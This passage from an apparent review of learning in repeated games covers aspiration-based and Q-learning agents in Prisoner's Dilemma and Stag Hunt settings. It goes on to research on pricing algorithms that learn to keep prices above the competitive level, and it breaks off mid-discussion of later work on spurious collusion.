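In a strict Nash equilibrium, a player's tendency to deviate shrinks on average as long as the other player doesn't deviate. But one player's deviation may disappoint the other, who then becomes more likely to deviate too. The disturbance may grow if each player's deviation can disappoint the other, but if at least one player's deviation does not, both return to their usual actions.

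The following examples use the same payoffs as before.

| Game and aspiration level | Outcome | Strict Nash equilibrium? | Does a lone departure leave the other player satisfied? | Under the average drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 | Both cooperate | No | No, she gets 0 | Unstable |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.5 | Both defect | Yes | Yes, she gets 4 | Stable |
| Chicken, 0.5 | Only one defects | Yes | Only if the defector is the one who departs | Stable |
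| Stag Hunt, 0.5 | Both cooperate | Yes | No, she gets 0 | Stable |
| Stag Hunt, 2 | Both cooperate | Yes | No, she gets 0 | Unstable |

The theorem doesn't settle the two Stag Hunt cases, because it doesn't determine whether a strict Nash equilibrium is stable when every departure disappoints the other player. Stability then depends on how strong the disappointment is. In this game, a player who departs loses 1, and her partner falls short of his aspiration by A. Cooperation is stable if A is below 1 and unstable if A is above 1.

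In their 2001 model, Bendor and colleagues called an outcome "protected" if any one player can abandon it without hurting the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is protected and mutual cooperation isn't. Izquierdo concluded that outcomes tend to be most stable when they are both strict Nash equilibria and protected. He also found support for this with players who recall a similar past situation and reuse what worked in it.

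Nash reasoning therefore predicts the players' behaviour only in part. With an aspiration level of 0.5, slow learning and occasional mistakes both favour mutual defection, as standard theory predicts. With an aspiration level of 2, they also keep players from lasting cooperation, but the players hover around 37% cooperation instead of settling at the Nash equilibrium, because mutual defection disappoints them. The theorem helps predict which outcomes will last only among those that satisfy the players.

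### What later proofs cover

The claim that only mutual defection is stochastically stable at an aspiration level of 0.5 rests on simulations and an argument based on counting players' mistakes. Izquierdo and colleagues left a general proof for future work, and later proofs deal with other learning rules.

The closest result is in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (Chasparis, 2017). The players learn in steps of constant size and occasionally pick an action at random. Chasparis proved that, as these random picks become rarer, long-run behaviour can be described by a simple chain of jumps between settled outcomes. In each jump, one player picks at random, and everyone then learns without further random picks until they settle again. Two players picking at random together is so much rarer that it can be left out of the calculation.

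The proof doesn't cover the game with an aspiration level of 0.5. It requires every payoff to be positive, and in its model every payoff strengthens the action that produced it. A Bush-Mosteller learner with an aspiration level of 0.5 becomes less likely to cooperate after cooperating and getting 0. If the result did hold for this game, it would confirm the simulations, because one slip can move a pair from mutual cooperation to mutual defection but not back, so the chain would end at mutual defection.

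Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, added an aspiration level that slowly follows each player's payoffs. He proved that only Nash equilibria in which no player randomises can be stochastically stable if slips are rare, steps are small and disappointing payoffs reinforce very little. The result covers games in which players can always reach such an equilibrium through a series of changes, each benefiting the player who makes it, provided that a player who departs from an equilibrium is always worse off. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of these games, and its only such equilibrium is mutual defection. But learners in the baseline game escape mutual defection because disappointing payoffs push them away from the action they have just taken, whereas in this model such payoffs only reinforce that action less.

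The choice of rule matters in the Stag Hunt too. With Bush-Mosteller learners who aspire to 0.5, counting the slips needed to upset each outcome favours mutual defection, because one slip can upset cooperation but upsetting defection takes two together. Chasparis proved the opposite for his aspiration rule, under which the better equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one. In his simulations, players chose it almost all the time in the longest runs, whereas the version of the rule without aspirations mostly led them to the safer equilibrium with lower payoffs. Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011) had shown similarly, in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, that players who keep an action as long as its payoff exceeds their aspiration can be made to choose an efficient outcome as often as one likes. Dolgopolov's proof that Q-learners can end up cooperating in the Prisoner's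 Dilemma also concerns stochastic stability.

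## Chance and cooperation among Q-learning agents, since 2011

Most recent research on learned cooperation uses Q-learning, a method from computer science, instead of the Bush-Mosteller rule. A Q-learning agent estimates the value of each action, called its Q-value, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, rather than forming habits that grow stronger or weaker. Q-learners can also stumble into cooperation by chance, but through a different mechanism.

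### How a Q-learner updates and explores

After each round, the agent adjusts the value of the action it has just taken:

new Q = Q + α × [payoff + d × (highest Q-value available next round) − Q]

Here α is the learning rate and d is the discount factor, which sets the weight on later rounds. When d is 0, the Q-value is a running estimate of the action's immediate payoff.

An agent that always takes the highest-valued action may never learn that it has undervalued the other one. Most models therefore add exploration. With probability ε the agent picks an action at random, so with two actions it takes the lower-valued one in a fraction ε/2 of rounds.

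An agent without memory has two Q-values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. An agent that remembers the last round has eight, one for each action after each of the four possible outcomes, so unlike the memoryless agent, it can learn to react to what its partner did.

### The other action as a benchmark

In the baseline game, with d at 0 and α at 0.1, an agent without memory might value cooperating at 2.5 and defecting at 1.5. If its partner defects, the payoff of 0 lowers the value of cooperating to 2.25, which is still higher, so the agent keeps cooperating. It switches to defecting only after five such rounds, when the value of cooperating has dropped to 1.48. A Bush-Mosteller learner would have become less likely to cooperate after the first round.

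A Q-learner has no fixed aspiration level, but the value of the other action plays a similar role. Suppose two agents both value defecting at 2 and cooperating at 1.5. They defect, get 1 each time, and after seven rounds the value of defecting has fallen to 1.48. Both then switch to cooperating in the same round and get 3. The low payoffs from mutual defection have led both agents to cooperate, much as they do with Bush-Mosteller learners. But if one agent's values are slightly different, it switches in a different round and gets 0 for cooperating alone, which lowers the value it assigns to cooperating.

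Q-learners stop resembling Bush-Mosteller learners once they cooperate. A Bush-Mosteller learner with an aspiration level of 2 stays satisfied with the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation. A Q-learner occasionally explores defection and gets 4, which raises its estimate of the value of defecting. Rounds of mutual cooperation don't lower that estimate, because they update only the value of cooperating. After enough exploration the estimate passes 3 and the agent defects.

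Starting values resemble aspirations more closely. If an agent begins with very high values for both actions, every early payoff falls below its estimates, so it keeps switching. This effect fades as the estimates approach the real payoffs, whereas a fixed aspiration level never adjusts.

### Cooperation without memory

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed two memoryless agents whose values are identical. While they cooperate, exploration slowly raises the value of defecting until it overtakes the value of cooperating. Both then defect and update the value of defecting in nearly every round, so it falls quickly and they return to cooperating.

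In a Prisoner's Dilemma where a cooperator gives up c and the other player gains b, the average dynamics can sustain this pattern if the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b). The baseline game has c = 1 and b = 3, so the limit is about 0.42. With ε at 0.1, the formula from Geng and colleagues implies cooperation in about 92% of rounds. They call this a pseudo-equilibrium because the agents would still earn more by defecting and fail to learn this only because they explore too little.

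Separate agents rarely have identical Q-values. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their agents used a smoother form of exploration, in which an action's probability rises with its Q-value. One pair started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and seemed to settle into mutual cooperation, but cooperation collapsed after about two million rounds and the pair ended up oscillating indefinitely.

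Goll and colleagues reproduced both the long cooperation and its end with a model that has no randomness. Cooperation takes long to end because, under the update rule, an agent that rarely takes an action is slow to correct its estimate of that action's value. The slow Bush-Mosteller pairs showed the reverse pattern, since they looked stuck at low cooperation but were certain to cooperate in the end.

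*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that, across its class of memoryless learners, only the Nash outcome is stochastically stable when exploration takes the place of mistakes.

### What one round of memory adds

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied agents that remember the last round. When exploration is rare, only three strategies can be stable if both agents use them:

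- Always defect.
- Grim trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation.
- Win-stay, lose-shift, the simpletons' rule, which cooperates after matching moves and defects after mismatched ones.

Q-learners have to discover win-stay, lose-shift for themselves, and will keep to it only if it pays.

In the baseline game, an agent that defects from mutual cooperation gets 4. Both agents then defect for one round, get 1 each, and cooperate again. Over those two rounds, defecting is worth 4 + d and cooperating is worth 3 + 3d, so the rule is stable if the discount factor d is above one half. Grim trigger is stable if d is above one third, but a single exploratory defection ends cooperation, which resumes only when both agents happen to explore cooperation in the same round. Always defecting is stable at any discount factor.

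So agents can learn to cooperate robustly, but mutual defection is always there as an alternative. What decides between them?

### Separating luck from average learning

In Barfuss and Meylahn's main game, an agent's reward is 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator and −0.2 for cooperating with a defector. The agents learn by Expected SARSA, which is closely related to Q-learning but uses the average value of the next round's actions instead of the highest. In an ordinary run with α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and d = 0.98, Barfuss and Meylahn started 1,000 pairs of agents from random values. After roughly a million rounds, almost all the pairs cooperated almost all the time.

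To find the cause, Barfuss and Meylahn took the randomness out and then put it back.

| How the agents learn | Share of pairs that reach win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|
| Jump straight to the best reply to the partner's current strategy | At most 1.6% |
| Move gradually, using exact average payoffs | At most 40–50% |
| Move gradually, using averages from a limited sample of rounds | Over 80% |

In the second row, only the starting values are random. The highest shares required α and ε to be below about 0.1. In the third row, the agents hold their strategies fixed for a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds and then update from what they saw. An infinite batch would be equivalent to the second row, and a batch of one round is ordinary learning.

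Random fluctuations therefore roughly double the share of cooperative pairs. The true effect may be larger, because the third row used α = 0.3, and at learning rates that high, more than half of the starting values led to mutual defection in the noise-free version.

A sample of 4,096 rounds still leaves much to chance. If two agents currently defect whatever happened before, and ε is 0.1, each cooperates in 5% of rounds, so both do so in only about ten rounds of the batch. A given agent then cooperates again in the next round about once every two batches. Its estimate of the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation therefore rests on a handful of observations, and a lucky one can reverse its choice.

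Chance also moves pairs out of cooperation, so noise alone can't explain why they accumulate there. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift withstands noise better than the other two strategies. In their simulations, its share kept growing, while the shares of the other two rose and then fell. They left a formal analysis for later. More noise didn't always lead to more cooperation. Varying the batch size between 1,000 and 10,000 had no consistent effect, and exploring in 30% of rounds led to little cooperation.

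In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) used the stability idea to predict that a strategy lasts longer if its preferred action beats the alternative by a wide margin, since a larger error is then needed to reverse the agent's choice. They let agents explore at a constant rate forever, so that no pair ever settles, and measured the share of time spent cooperating.

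In the baseline game with rare exploration, when two agents always defect, each gains 1 by defecting rather than cooperating. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the gain from continuing to cooperate is (3 + 3d) − (4 + d) = 2d − 1, which is less than 1 however patient the agents are, so defection should dominate. If R were 3.5 instead of 3, the gain would be 2.5d − 0.5, and cooperation should dominate once d is above 0.6.

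Meylahn and Schäfer tested the full formula, which allows for exploration, on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, running each from ten starting points for 200 million rounds. On their measure, a perfect predictor scores 1 and one that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would take up most of the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation, because many pairs also spent much of their time in one-sided defection. For the payoffs and exploration rate in Barfuss and Meylahn's batch experiment, the formula gives a threshold discount factor of about 0.90. They used 0.99, so the high cooperation they found is consistent with the formula.

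The formula does not include the learning rate, but the rate still affects how long the agents take to behave as predicted. When the agents learned slowly and explored little, pairs with different starting values sometimes still behaved differently after 200 million rounds.

### When noise produces cycles

Galla (2011), in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, found a different effect of sampling noise. His two players choose among always cooperating, always defecting and tit for tat, and play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma each time they meet. They aren't Q-learners, because they also update the strategies they didn't use, based on what those would have earned.

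In this model, noise-free players approach permanent defection if they don't forget old results, but gradual forgetting can lead them to settle into a mixture with a good deal of cooperation.

When the players judge each other from small samples, such as ten observed moves, the resulting noise turns the steady mixture into endless swings between cooperation and defection. This cycle follows from the payoffs. Tit for tat carries a small payoff penalty for its complexity, so always cooperating does slightly better against it. As unconditional cooperation spreads, defecting yields a high payoff. As defection spreads, tit for tat does better than unconditional cooperation, and the players return to it.

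Noise-free players circle in the same way, but their circles shrink until the players come to rest. Sampling errors keep pushing players away from the resting point. The size of these swings is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so observing four times as many moves halves them.

In Barfuss and Meylahn's model, noise moves agents from one stable strategy to another, and they stay longest in the cooperative one. In the case Galla simulated, the players' strategies circle a single fixed point, so noise can only disturb the cooperation they already have.

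### Why slow learning helps in one stag hunt and hurts in another

In the Bush-Mosteller model, slow learners can take millions of rounds to escape a poor outcome. Geng and colleagues found the same obstacle for Q-learners in a Stag Hunt (R=4, T=2, P=1, S=0) where two agents share one set of values and start out defecting. The rate of escape to cooperation falls exponentially with the batch size divided by the learning rate, so the agents escaped sooner with smaller batches. Halving the learning rate roughly squares the probability of escape per update, so a chance of one in a thousand becomes one in a million.

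*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), a preprint from June, reports the opposite. It also simulates a Stag Hunt, in which hunting hare always yields 1, hunting stag together yields 4 and hunting stag alone yields nothing. Both agents start with even odds of choosing stag or hare. About half of the pairs settled on stag with the fastest learning, compared with about 90% at a learning rate of 0.1.

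The agents in this preprint follow an unusual rule:

new p = p + (1 − p) × α × (total reward from this action so far) / (4 × rounds played)

Here p, the probability of the action just taken, can never fall. An agent that hunts stag alone and gets nothing is therefore no less likely to hunt stag again, and becomes more likely to if hunting stag has been rewarded before. For the same reason, a pair that has settled on hare never abandons it, however slowly or quickly the agents learn. Their learning speed affects only which habit they form first.

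At the highest learning rate, the first few rounds decide whether the agents settle on stag or hare. If both hunt stag in round one, which has a one in four chance, each immediately becomes certain to hunt stag again. If both hunt hare, each agent's probability of hunting hare rises from 0.5 to 0.625. At a learning rate of 0.1, the same outcomes raise the probabilities only to 0.55 for stag and 0.5125 for hare. The agents therefore stay near even odds for many rounds, and luck averages out. Stag then earns an average of 1 per round (a payoff of 4 in a quarter of rounds) and hare earns 0.5, so the pull towards stag is twice as strong.

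Slow learners thus follow the average path of learning, as in the Bush-Mosteller model. In the baseline game, this means Bush-Mosteller learners have to wait for a lucky run of outcomes before they settle into cooperation. In this Stag Hunt, however, the average path leads to the best outcome when agents start out equally likely to choose either action, and chance mostly hinders them.

The outcome depends on the game as well as the learning rule. If the preprint's agents played the baseline game against an opponent equally likely to cooperate or defect, defecting would earn an average of 1.25 per round and cooperating 0.75, so slow learning would favour mutual defection. The time horizon explains little of the contrast, because more rounds wouldn't stop the preprint's agents from choosing hare.

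Fast learners were also more likely to settle on stag when, in 20–30% of rounds, they did the opposite of what they had chosen by mistake, but much higher error rates undid the benefit. At an error rate of 25%, two habitual hare hunters accidentally hunt stag together once in 16 rounds on average and discover the payoff of 4. A mistake by one of two stag hunters does less harm than it would among Bush-Mosteller learners, because the partner who gets nothing has no aspiration level to compare that payoff with.

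The preprint compares its simulations with an experiment in which 45 pairs of people played a Stag Hunt on a screen without knowing the payoffs. Both players went for the stag in 56% of rounds and for the hare in 27%. The experiment is weak evidence for the model because the players could watch each other move, which the simulated agents could not, and because it didn't vary how fast people learned.

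### Can agents cooperate without luck?

In Geng and colleagues' simulations of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with memory began by always defecting and ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift. Always defecting is a stable equilibrium, so agents learning from exact average payoffs would have kept defecting. These agents escaped because each update used only 64 sampled rounds. In a related public goods game on networks, agents with fewer neighbours had fewer observations per update and reached cooperation sooner.

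Differences in learning rates can also lead agents to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies agents that steadily adjust their strategy in whichever direction raises their own payoff. Pairs of such agents typically end in mutual defection. In a large population, adding a little noise led the agents to a generous form of tit for tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. So did giving them different learning rates without adding noise.

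According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), random shocks to payoffs raised cooperation among Q-learners when a few shocks were extremely large, but not when the shocks followed a bell curve.

The clearest case of cooperation without luck comes from Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their two agents remember the last round and share a single table of Q-values. They start by defecting in every situation, but with an exaggerated value for cooperating after mutual defection. Without any exploration, the following happens:

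1. Each round of mutual defection lowers the value of defecting again, until cooperating looks better. Both agents switch in the same round, because they read from the same table.
2. After that round of mutual cooperation they still defect, and the poor payoff lowers the value of defecting there too.
3. Eventually they cooperate after mutual cooperation as well, which completes win-stay, lose-shift.

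Bertrand and colleagues proved that this works for a range of starting values if the agents are patient enough, which in the baseline game means a discount factor above one half. They extended the proof to agents that explore a little and observed similar behaviour in deep Q-learning, where a neural network replaces the table.

As with Macy's learners, disappointing payoffs drive the agents out of mutual defection. Macy's learners had to wait until they happened to switch to cooperation together, but these agents share a Q-table, so their moves always match. The proof doesn't cover two agents that learn separately, because their values differ and they will often switch in different rounds.

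## Pricing algorithms that settle above the competitive price, 2000 to 2020

Two sellers in the same market face a social dilemma in which keeping prices high is cooperation and undercutting is defection. Suppose two stalls sell identical spring water, which costs them nothing. Customers buy 12 − p litres in total, where p is the lower price in dollars. They buy it all from the cheaper stall, or half from each if the prices are equal. If the stalls can charge only $6 or $4, their profits form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

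| Own price | Rival's price | Own profit |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | T = $32 |
| $6 | $6 | R = $18 |
| $4 | $4 | P = $16 |
| $6 | $4 | S = $0 |

The customers make no choices in this game, but they are worse off when the stalls cooperate. When both stalls raise their price from $4 to $6, the stalls gain $4 in total and the customers lose $14, counting both the higher price and the water they no longer buy. Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is above the market's one-shot Nash equilibrium price.

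Bush-Mosteller learners would rarely settle on the high price here, because it is only slightly more profitable than the low one. With an aspiration level of $17, sharing the market at $6 gives a stimulus of 0.06, while being undercut gives −1. If each stall charges $6 with probability 0.9 and has a learning rate of 0.5, the chance that neither ever undercuts again is about 0.1%, compared with 44% in the baseline game.

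### Firms that keep up with the average

In *Keeping up with the Joneses*, Dixon (2000) found a way for firms to reach high prices without such long runs of luck. His economy has many separate markets with two firms each. A firm that earns at least its aspiration level repeats its strategy, and a firm that earns less tries another at random. All firms aspire to roughly the economy's average profit. Dixon justifies this by pressure from capital markets, since firms with below-average profits risk bankruptcy, takeover or a change of managers.

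Imagine a thousand spring-water markets, of which just one has settled at $6. Firms in the other markets average $16 each, whether both charge $4 or one undercuts the other. The economy's average is therefore slightly above $16, and every firm earning $16 or nothing is dissatisfied. If dissatisfied firms pick either price with equal odds, the markets change as follows:

- If both firms charge $4, both experiment. There is a 25% chance that both move to $6, a 50% chance that only one does, and a 25% chance that neither does.
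- If one firm undercuts the other, only the undercut firm experiments. Half the time it also moves to $4, which leaves both firms dissatisfied.
- If both firms charge $6, they earn at least the average and stay there.

A market that starts with both firms at $4 takes eight rounds on average to settle permanently at $6. Dixon proved that in any economy of this kind, the share of collusive markets approaches 100% if some markets are collusive at some point.

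In Dixon's model, as in stochastic collusion, mutual defection disappoints both players, and they escape when their blind experiments happen to match. Undercutting tends to end in a low price for both firms, because the undercut firm starts searching for something better. But Dixon's firms do not build up habits, so a single matching move is enough to hold them at the high price, whereas Bush-Mosteller learners need a run of matching moves. The aspirations of Dixon's firms also depend on other markets. As more markets collude, average profit rises, and competing becomes less satisfying even for firms whose own profits have not changed.

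The result depends on firms not knowing what is best for them. If every dissatisfied firm switched to its best reply, the undercut firms would all move to the low price, and no new market would become collusive. Dixon showed that even a small amount of random choice restores the drift towards collusion.

Stable collusion also requires mutual cooperation to earn a pair of firms at least as much in total as one-sided defection. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T=6, R=2, P=1 and S=0, one-sided defection pays the pair 6 and mutual cooperation only 4. The average profit per firm across the economy can then rise above 2, which makes colluding firms dissatisfied too. When firms experiment at random, only one market in eight is collusive at any time in the long run.

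Differences between firms cause a similar problem. If one firm in each market is slightly less efficient, it earns less than the average even when every market colludes, so it keeps experimenting. Dixon could restore collusion by lowering the inefficient firms' aspirations, but then some economies got stuck in competition.

### People who competed first and colluded later

Firms that compare themselves with rivals in their own market, rather than with the whole economy, can end up at the competitive price instead of above it. When firms choose how much to produce and all sell at the same price, the largest producer earns the most as long as that price exceeds the unit cost. Firms that copy the most successful rival therefore keep raising output until the price falls to cost.

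*From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people started this way and then changed their behavior. The 72 participants played in groups of two or three for 1,200 four-second rounds, with new partners every 400 rounds. They chose quantities and saw everyone's quantities and profits, but nobody told them how quantities determined profits. The next table compares the median results for pairs with three theoretical benchmarks.

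| | Quantity per player | Profit per player |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum joint profit | 0.1 | 69 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 40 |
| Perfect competition | 6 | 10 |
| Participants, first 50 rounds | 4.54 | 23.7 |
| Participants, last 400 rounds | 0.28 | 68.5 |

Earlier similar experiments had stopped after about 50 rounds, so they recorded only the competitive phase. Groups of three also moved toward collusion, but less far. Their median quantity fell from 3.46 to 2.08, below the Nash quantity of 2.67 but still far from full collusion.

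At first the participants mostly copied whoever had produced the most. Later they moved towards the average quantity of the others, and to some extent they kept adjusting in the same direction if the last change had raised their profit. Matching discourages cheating, because when one player expands output, her rival soon does too. It also lets a pair recover, because the rival also matches a return to low output. The average spell of collusion in pairs lengthened from 24 rounds in the first block to 174 in the last.

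The participants learned all this without understanding the game very well. In a paid quiz, none of the 12 people asked about pairs realised that the Nash quantity was a better reply to itself than twice that quantity. This fits the idea that people can learn to collude by trial and error. But all 12 knew that they could gain by overproducing against a colluding rival, and collusion tended to collapse in the last few rounds of a block. Bush-Mosteller learners would have kept cooperating to the end, so fear of the rival's response must have helped sustain collusion in these pairs.

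### Q-learning firms that cannot punish

*Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) simulated firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce, using Q-learning programs that estimate the value of each action from experience. The firms generally learned to restrict output, which raised prices, even when they could not punish each other. They seldom restricted it as far as a monopolist would.

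In an earlier report, Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, analysed how this can happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their agents cannot remember past moves. The learning rate is 1, so an agent values each action at the last payoff it received from it. The agents explore very rarely, and the worse an action looks, the less often they try it. Under these assumptions, the agents end up cooperating if

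R − P > 2(P − S)

and defecting if the inequality runs the other way.

The condition compares how hard it is to leave each outcome. When both agents cooperate, each values defecting at P, so trying it appears to lose R − P, and one agent's experiment is enough to end cooperation. When both defect, each values cooperating at S, so trying it appears to lose P − S. This apparent loss counts twice because the agents escape only if both try cooperating in the same round. In the baseline game, R − P and 2(P − S) both equal 2, exactly on the boundary. In the spring-water market, R − P is 2 and 2(P − S) is 32, so these agents would settle on the low price.

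Waltman and Kaymak called their results collusion, but many economists reserve that word for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. Firms without memory can't do this, and their prices may be high only because their programs haven't learned that undercutting is more profitable. The difference matters in practice because a company would probably soon replace software that kept missing profits.

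### A market with fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set out to discover whether Q-learners could learn to collude in the economists' sense. Two firms sell similar but not identical products and set their prices at the same time. Each unit costs 1 to make. Customers can also buy nothing, and the share who buy from firm 1 is

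share of firm 1 = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. A firm that raises its price loses some customers to its rival and some to the option of buying nothing.

The one-shot Nash price in this market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. If those were the only two choices, the firms would play a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 0.37, R = 0.34, P = 0.22 and S = 0.12. In the simulations they could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price.

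Each program stores both prices from the previous round. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, with 15 prices to evaluate in each, so a program has to learn 3,375 values, and it updates only one per round. The discount factor is 0.95.

The programs explored by choosing prices at random, always at first and then steadily less often. In the main experiment, the probability of a random price in round t was e^(−0.000004t), which falls to 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues stopped a session once neither program's highest-rated price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. Nearly all sessions settled, taking about 400,000 rounds when there was little exploration and several million when there was a lot.

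To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues used a profit-gain index:

profit gain = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The index is 0 if the firms earn the one-shot Nash profit and 1 if they share the full monopoly profit. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across all the settings and was 0.85 in the main experiment, where each firm earned a profit of about 0.32, compared with 0.22 at the Nash price.

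The next table shows how the index changed when Calvano and colleagues altered one feature of the main experiment at a time.

| Change | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm has a quarter of the other's unit cost | 71% |
| Demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| Another firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |
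| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

Collusion is harder with more firms, but part of the drop in the index comes from each program having more to learn. With four firms, each program has over 750,000 values to estimate. When Calvano and colleagues gave the programs more time to explore in three-firm markets, the index rose from 64% to nearly 75%. People seem more sensitive to the number of firms. Friedman and colleagues' participants averaged about 57% on the same index in pairs and 26% in groups of three during their last 400 rounds, though they played in a different kind of market and for far fewer rounds than the programs.

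The bottom row shows that prices fell close to the competitive level when firms cared little about later rounds and so had no reason to avoid punishment. Programs without memory also earned little more than the Nash profit. The index could reach about 12% simply because the exact Nash price was not among the 15 options. So in this market, unlike in Waltman and Kaymak's, high prices mostly disappeared when punishment was impossible or pointless.

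### Forcing a program to cheat

Calvano and colleagues then tested for punishment directly. Once a pair of programs had settled, they forced one to undercut the other for a single round, at the price that would earn it the most in that round. From the next round on, both programs followed the strategies they had already learned.

Suppose both firms have settled at a price of 1.78. When one cuts its price, the other drops to about 1.54 in the next round. Both then raise their prices gradually and are usually back at 1.78 within five to seven rounds. The firm that cut first earns more in the first round, but its discounted profits fall by 3–4% overall. Such cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

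When one program is forced to cheat with a small price cut, both programs then go below that price before climbing again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this is punishment, because a system that was merely stable would move straight back to its resting point. The cheater lowers its price further even though its rival's price was still high in the round before, as a firm expecting retaliation would. Across the different settings, harsher punishment also went with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

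The forced-defection test distinguishes these programs from Bush-Mosteller learners, whose apparent retaliation comes only from new learning. If the learners' probabilities were frozen before the defection, the victim would keep cooperating. The pricing programs can respond without further learning because their existing strategies depend on the last round's prices.

In about half of the main experiment's sessions, each firm's pricing strategy was an exact best reply to the other's, so the pair formed a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In the rest, the firms typically earned only a fraction of a percent less than they would have with a best reply. The strategies were less reliable in situations that rarely arose.

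Chance still strongly affected where each pair ended up. In only 28% of sessions did both firms settle on the same price and charge it in every round. In another 37% the firms charged constant but different prices, and in 36% their prices cycled. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each program's strategy was largely specific to its original rival. The new pairs returned to high profits in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs had taken.

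The test shows what the programs do after they have settled, but not why prices first rose. Later researchers have proposed explanations that don't involve punishment.

### Taking turns

Two firms that continue in the same direction after a gain and reverse after a loss reach the joint maximum if they adjust simultaneously, but the Nash equilibrium if they take turns. Klein (2018) notes in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* that even the simultaneous result can fail after minor changes to the payoffs, as Izquierdo and Izquierdo found in 2015.

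Klein studied Q-learners that take turns setting prices, reasoning that competing programs are unlikely to update at exactly the same moment. Each firm keeps its price while its rival moves, then chooses a new one based only on the rival's current price. His market is equivalent to the spring-water market with seven possible prices, from $0 to $12 in steps of $2, so each program has only 49 values to learn.

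After 500,000 rounds, 667 of 1,000 pairs had reached a Nash equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, and 241 of these charged the monopoly price of $6. Klein then forced one firm in each of the 241 pairs to cut its price. The two firms undercut each other for a few rounds and then returned to $6, and the firm that was forced to cut its price lost money overall.

With prices in steps of 50 cents, the programs usually fell into a cycle instead. They undercut each other a little at a time until one of them jumped back to a high price and the decline began again. The same firm always made the jump, so it bore the cost of a recovery that also benefited its rival. Average profits remained above the competitive level, but hardly any of these pairs were in a Nash equilibrium, because usually only one firm was playing a best reply to its rival. The high profits in this version therefore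 result partly from imperfect learning as well as from punishment.

These simulations alarmed competition authorities because they showed that programs can learn to collude without instructions or communication, but they did not model the software that shops used. Klein calls his simulation a proof of concept and thinks it unlikely that any real pricing program relies on Q-learning alone. Q-learning needs many rounds of costly experiments, and it may have to learn again whenever costs, demand or competitors change. At the midpoint of Calvano and colleagues' settings, programs took 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be about eight years for two shops that changed their prices every five minutes.

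## Do algorithms reach high prices by chance coordination? Research since 2021

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing programs that learn to charge high prices may also retaliate when a rival undercuts them. This retaliation may not be what keeps prices high. Perhaps a firm could gain by undercutting, but the programs never discover this because they learn at the same time and their experiments happen to coincide.

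In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) distinguish genuine collusion, where punishment sustains high prices, from spurious collusion, where the programs merely miss a chance to earn more. They accept that both occur, but attribute the spurious kind to a particular way of exploring. In *Less than meets the eye*, Lambin (2024) argues that Calvano and colleagues' 2020 results were spurious too. In his account, simultaneous experiments and slow learning produced both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and neither caused the other.

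If Lambin is right, pricing programs cooperate without threats, as Macy's learners do. But several mechanisms could produce spurious collusion, and some of them depend very little on chance.

### How separate learners become linked

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied two Q-learners without memory, Alice and Bob. Each has $2 and can put it into a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and then split equally. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and at g = 1.5 its payoffs can be found by halving each payoff in the baseline game and then adding 1.5.

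In the simulations, Alice and Bob mostly defected when g was low. When g was high, they mostly cooperated, with short bouts of defection at irregular intervals. These bouts couldn't have been retaliation, since neither remembered what the other had done.

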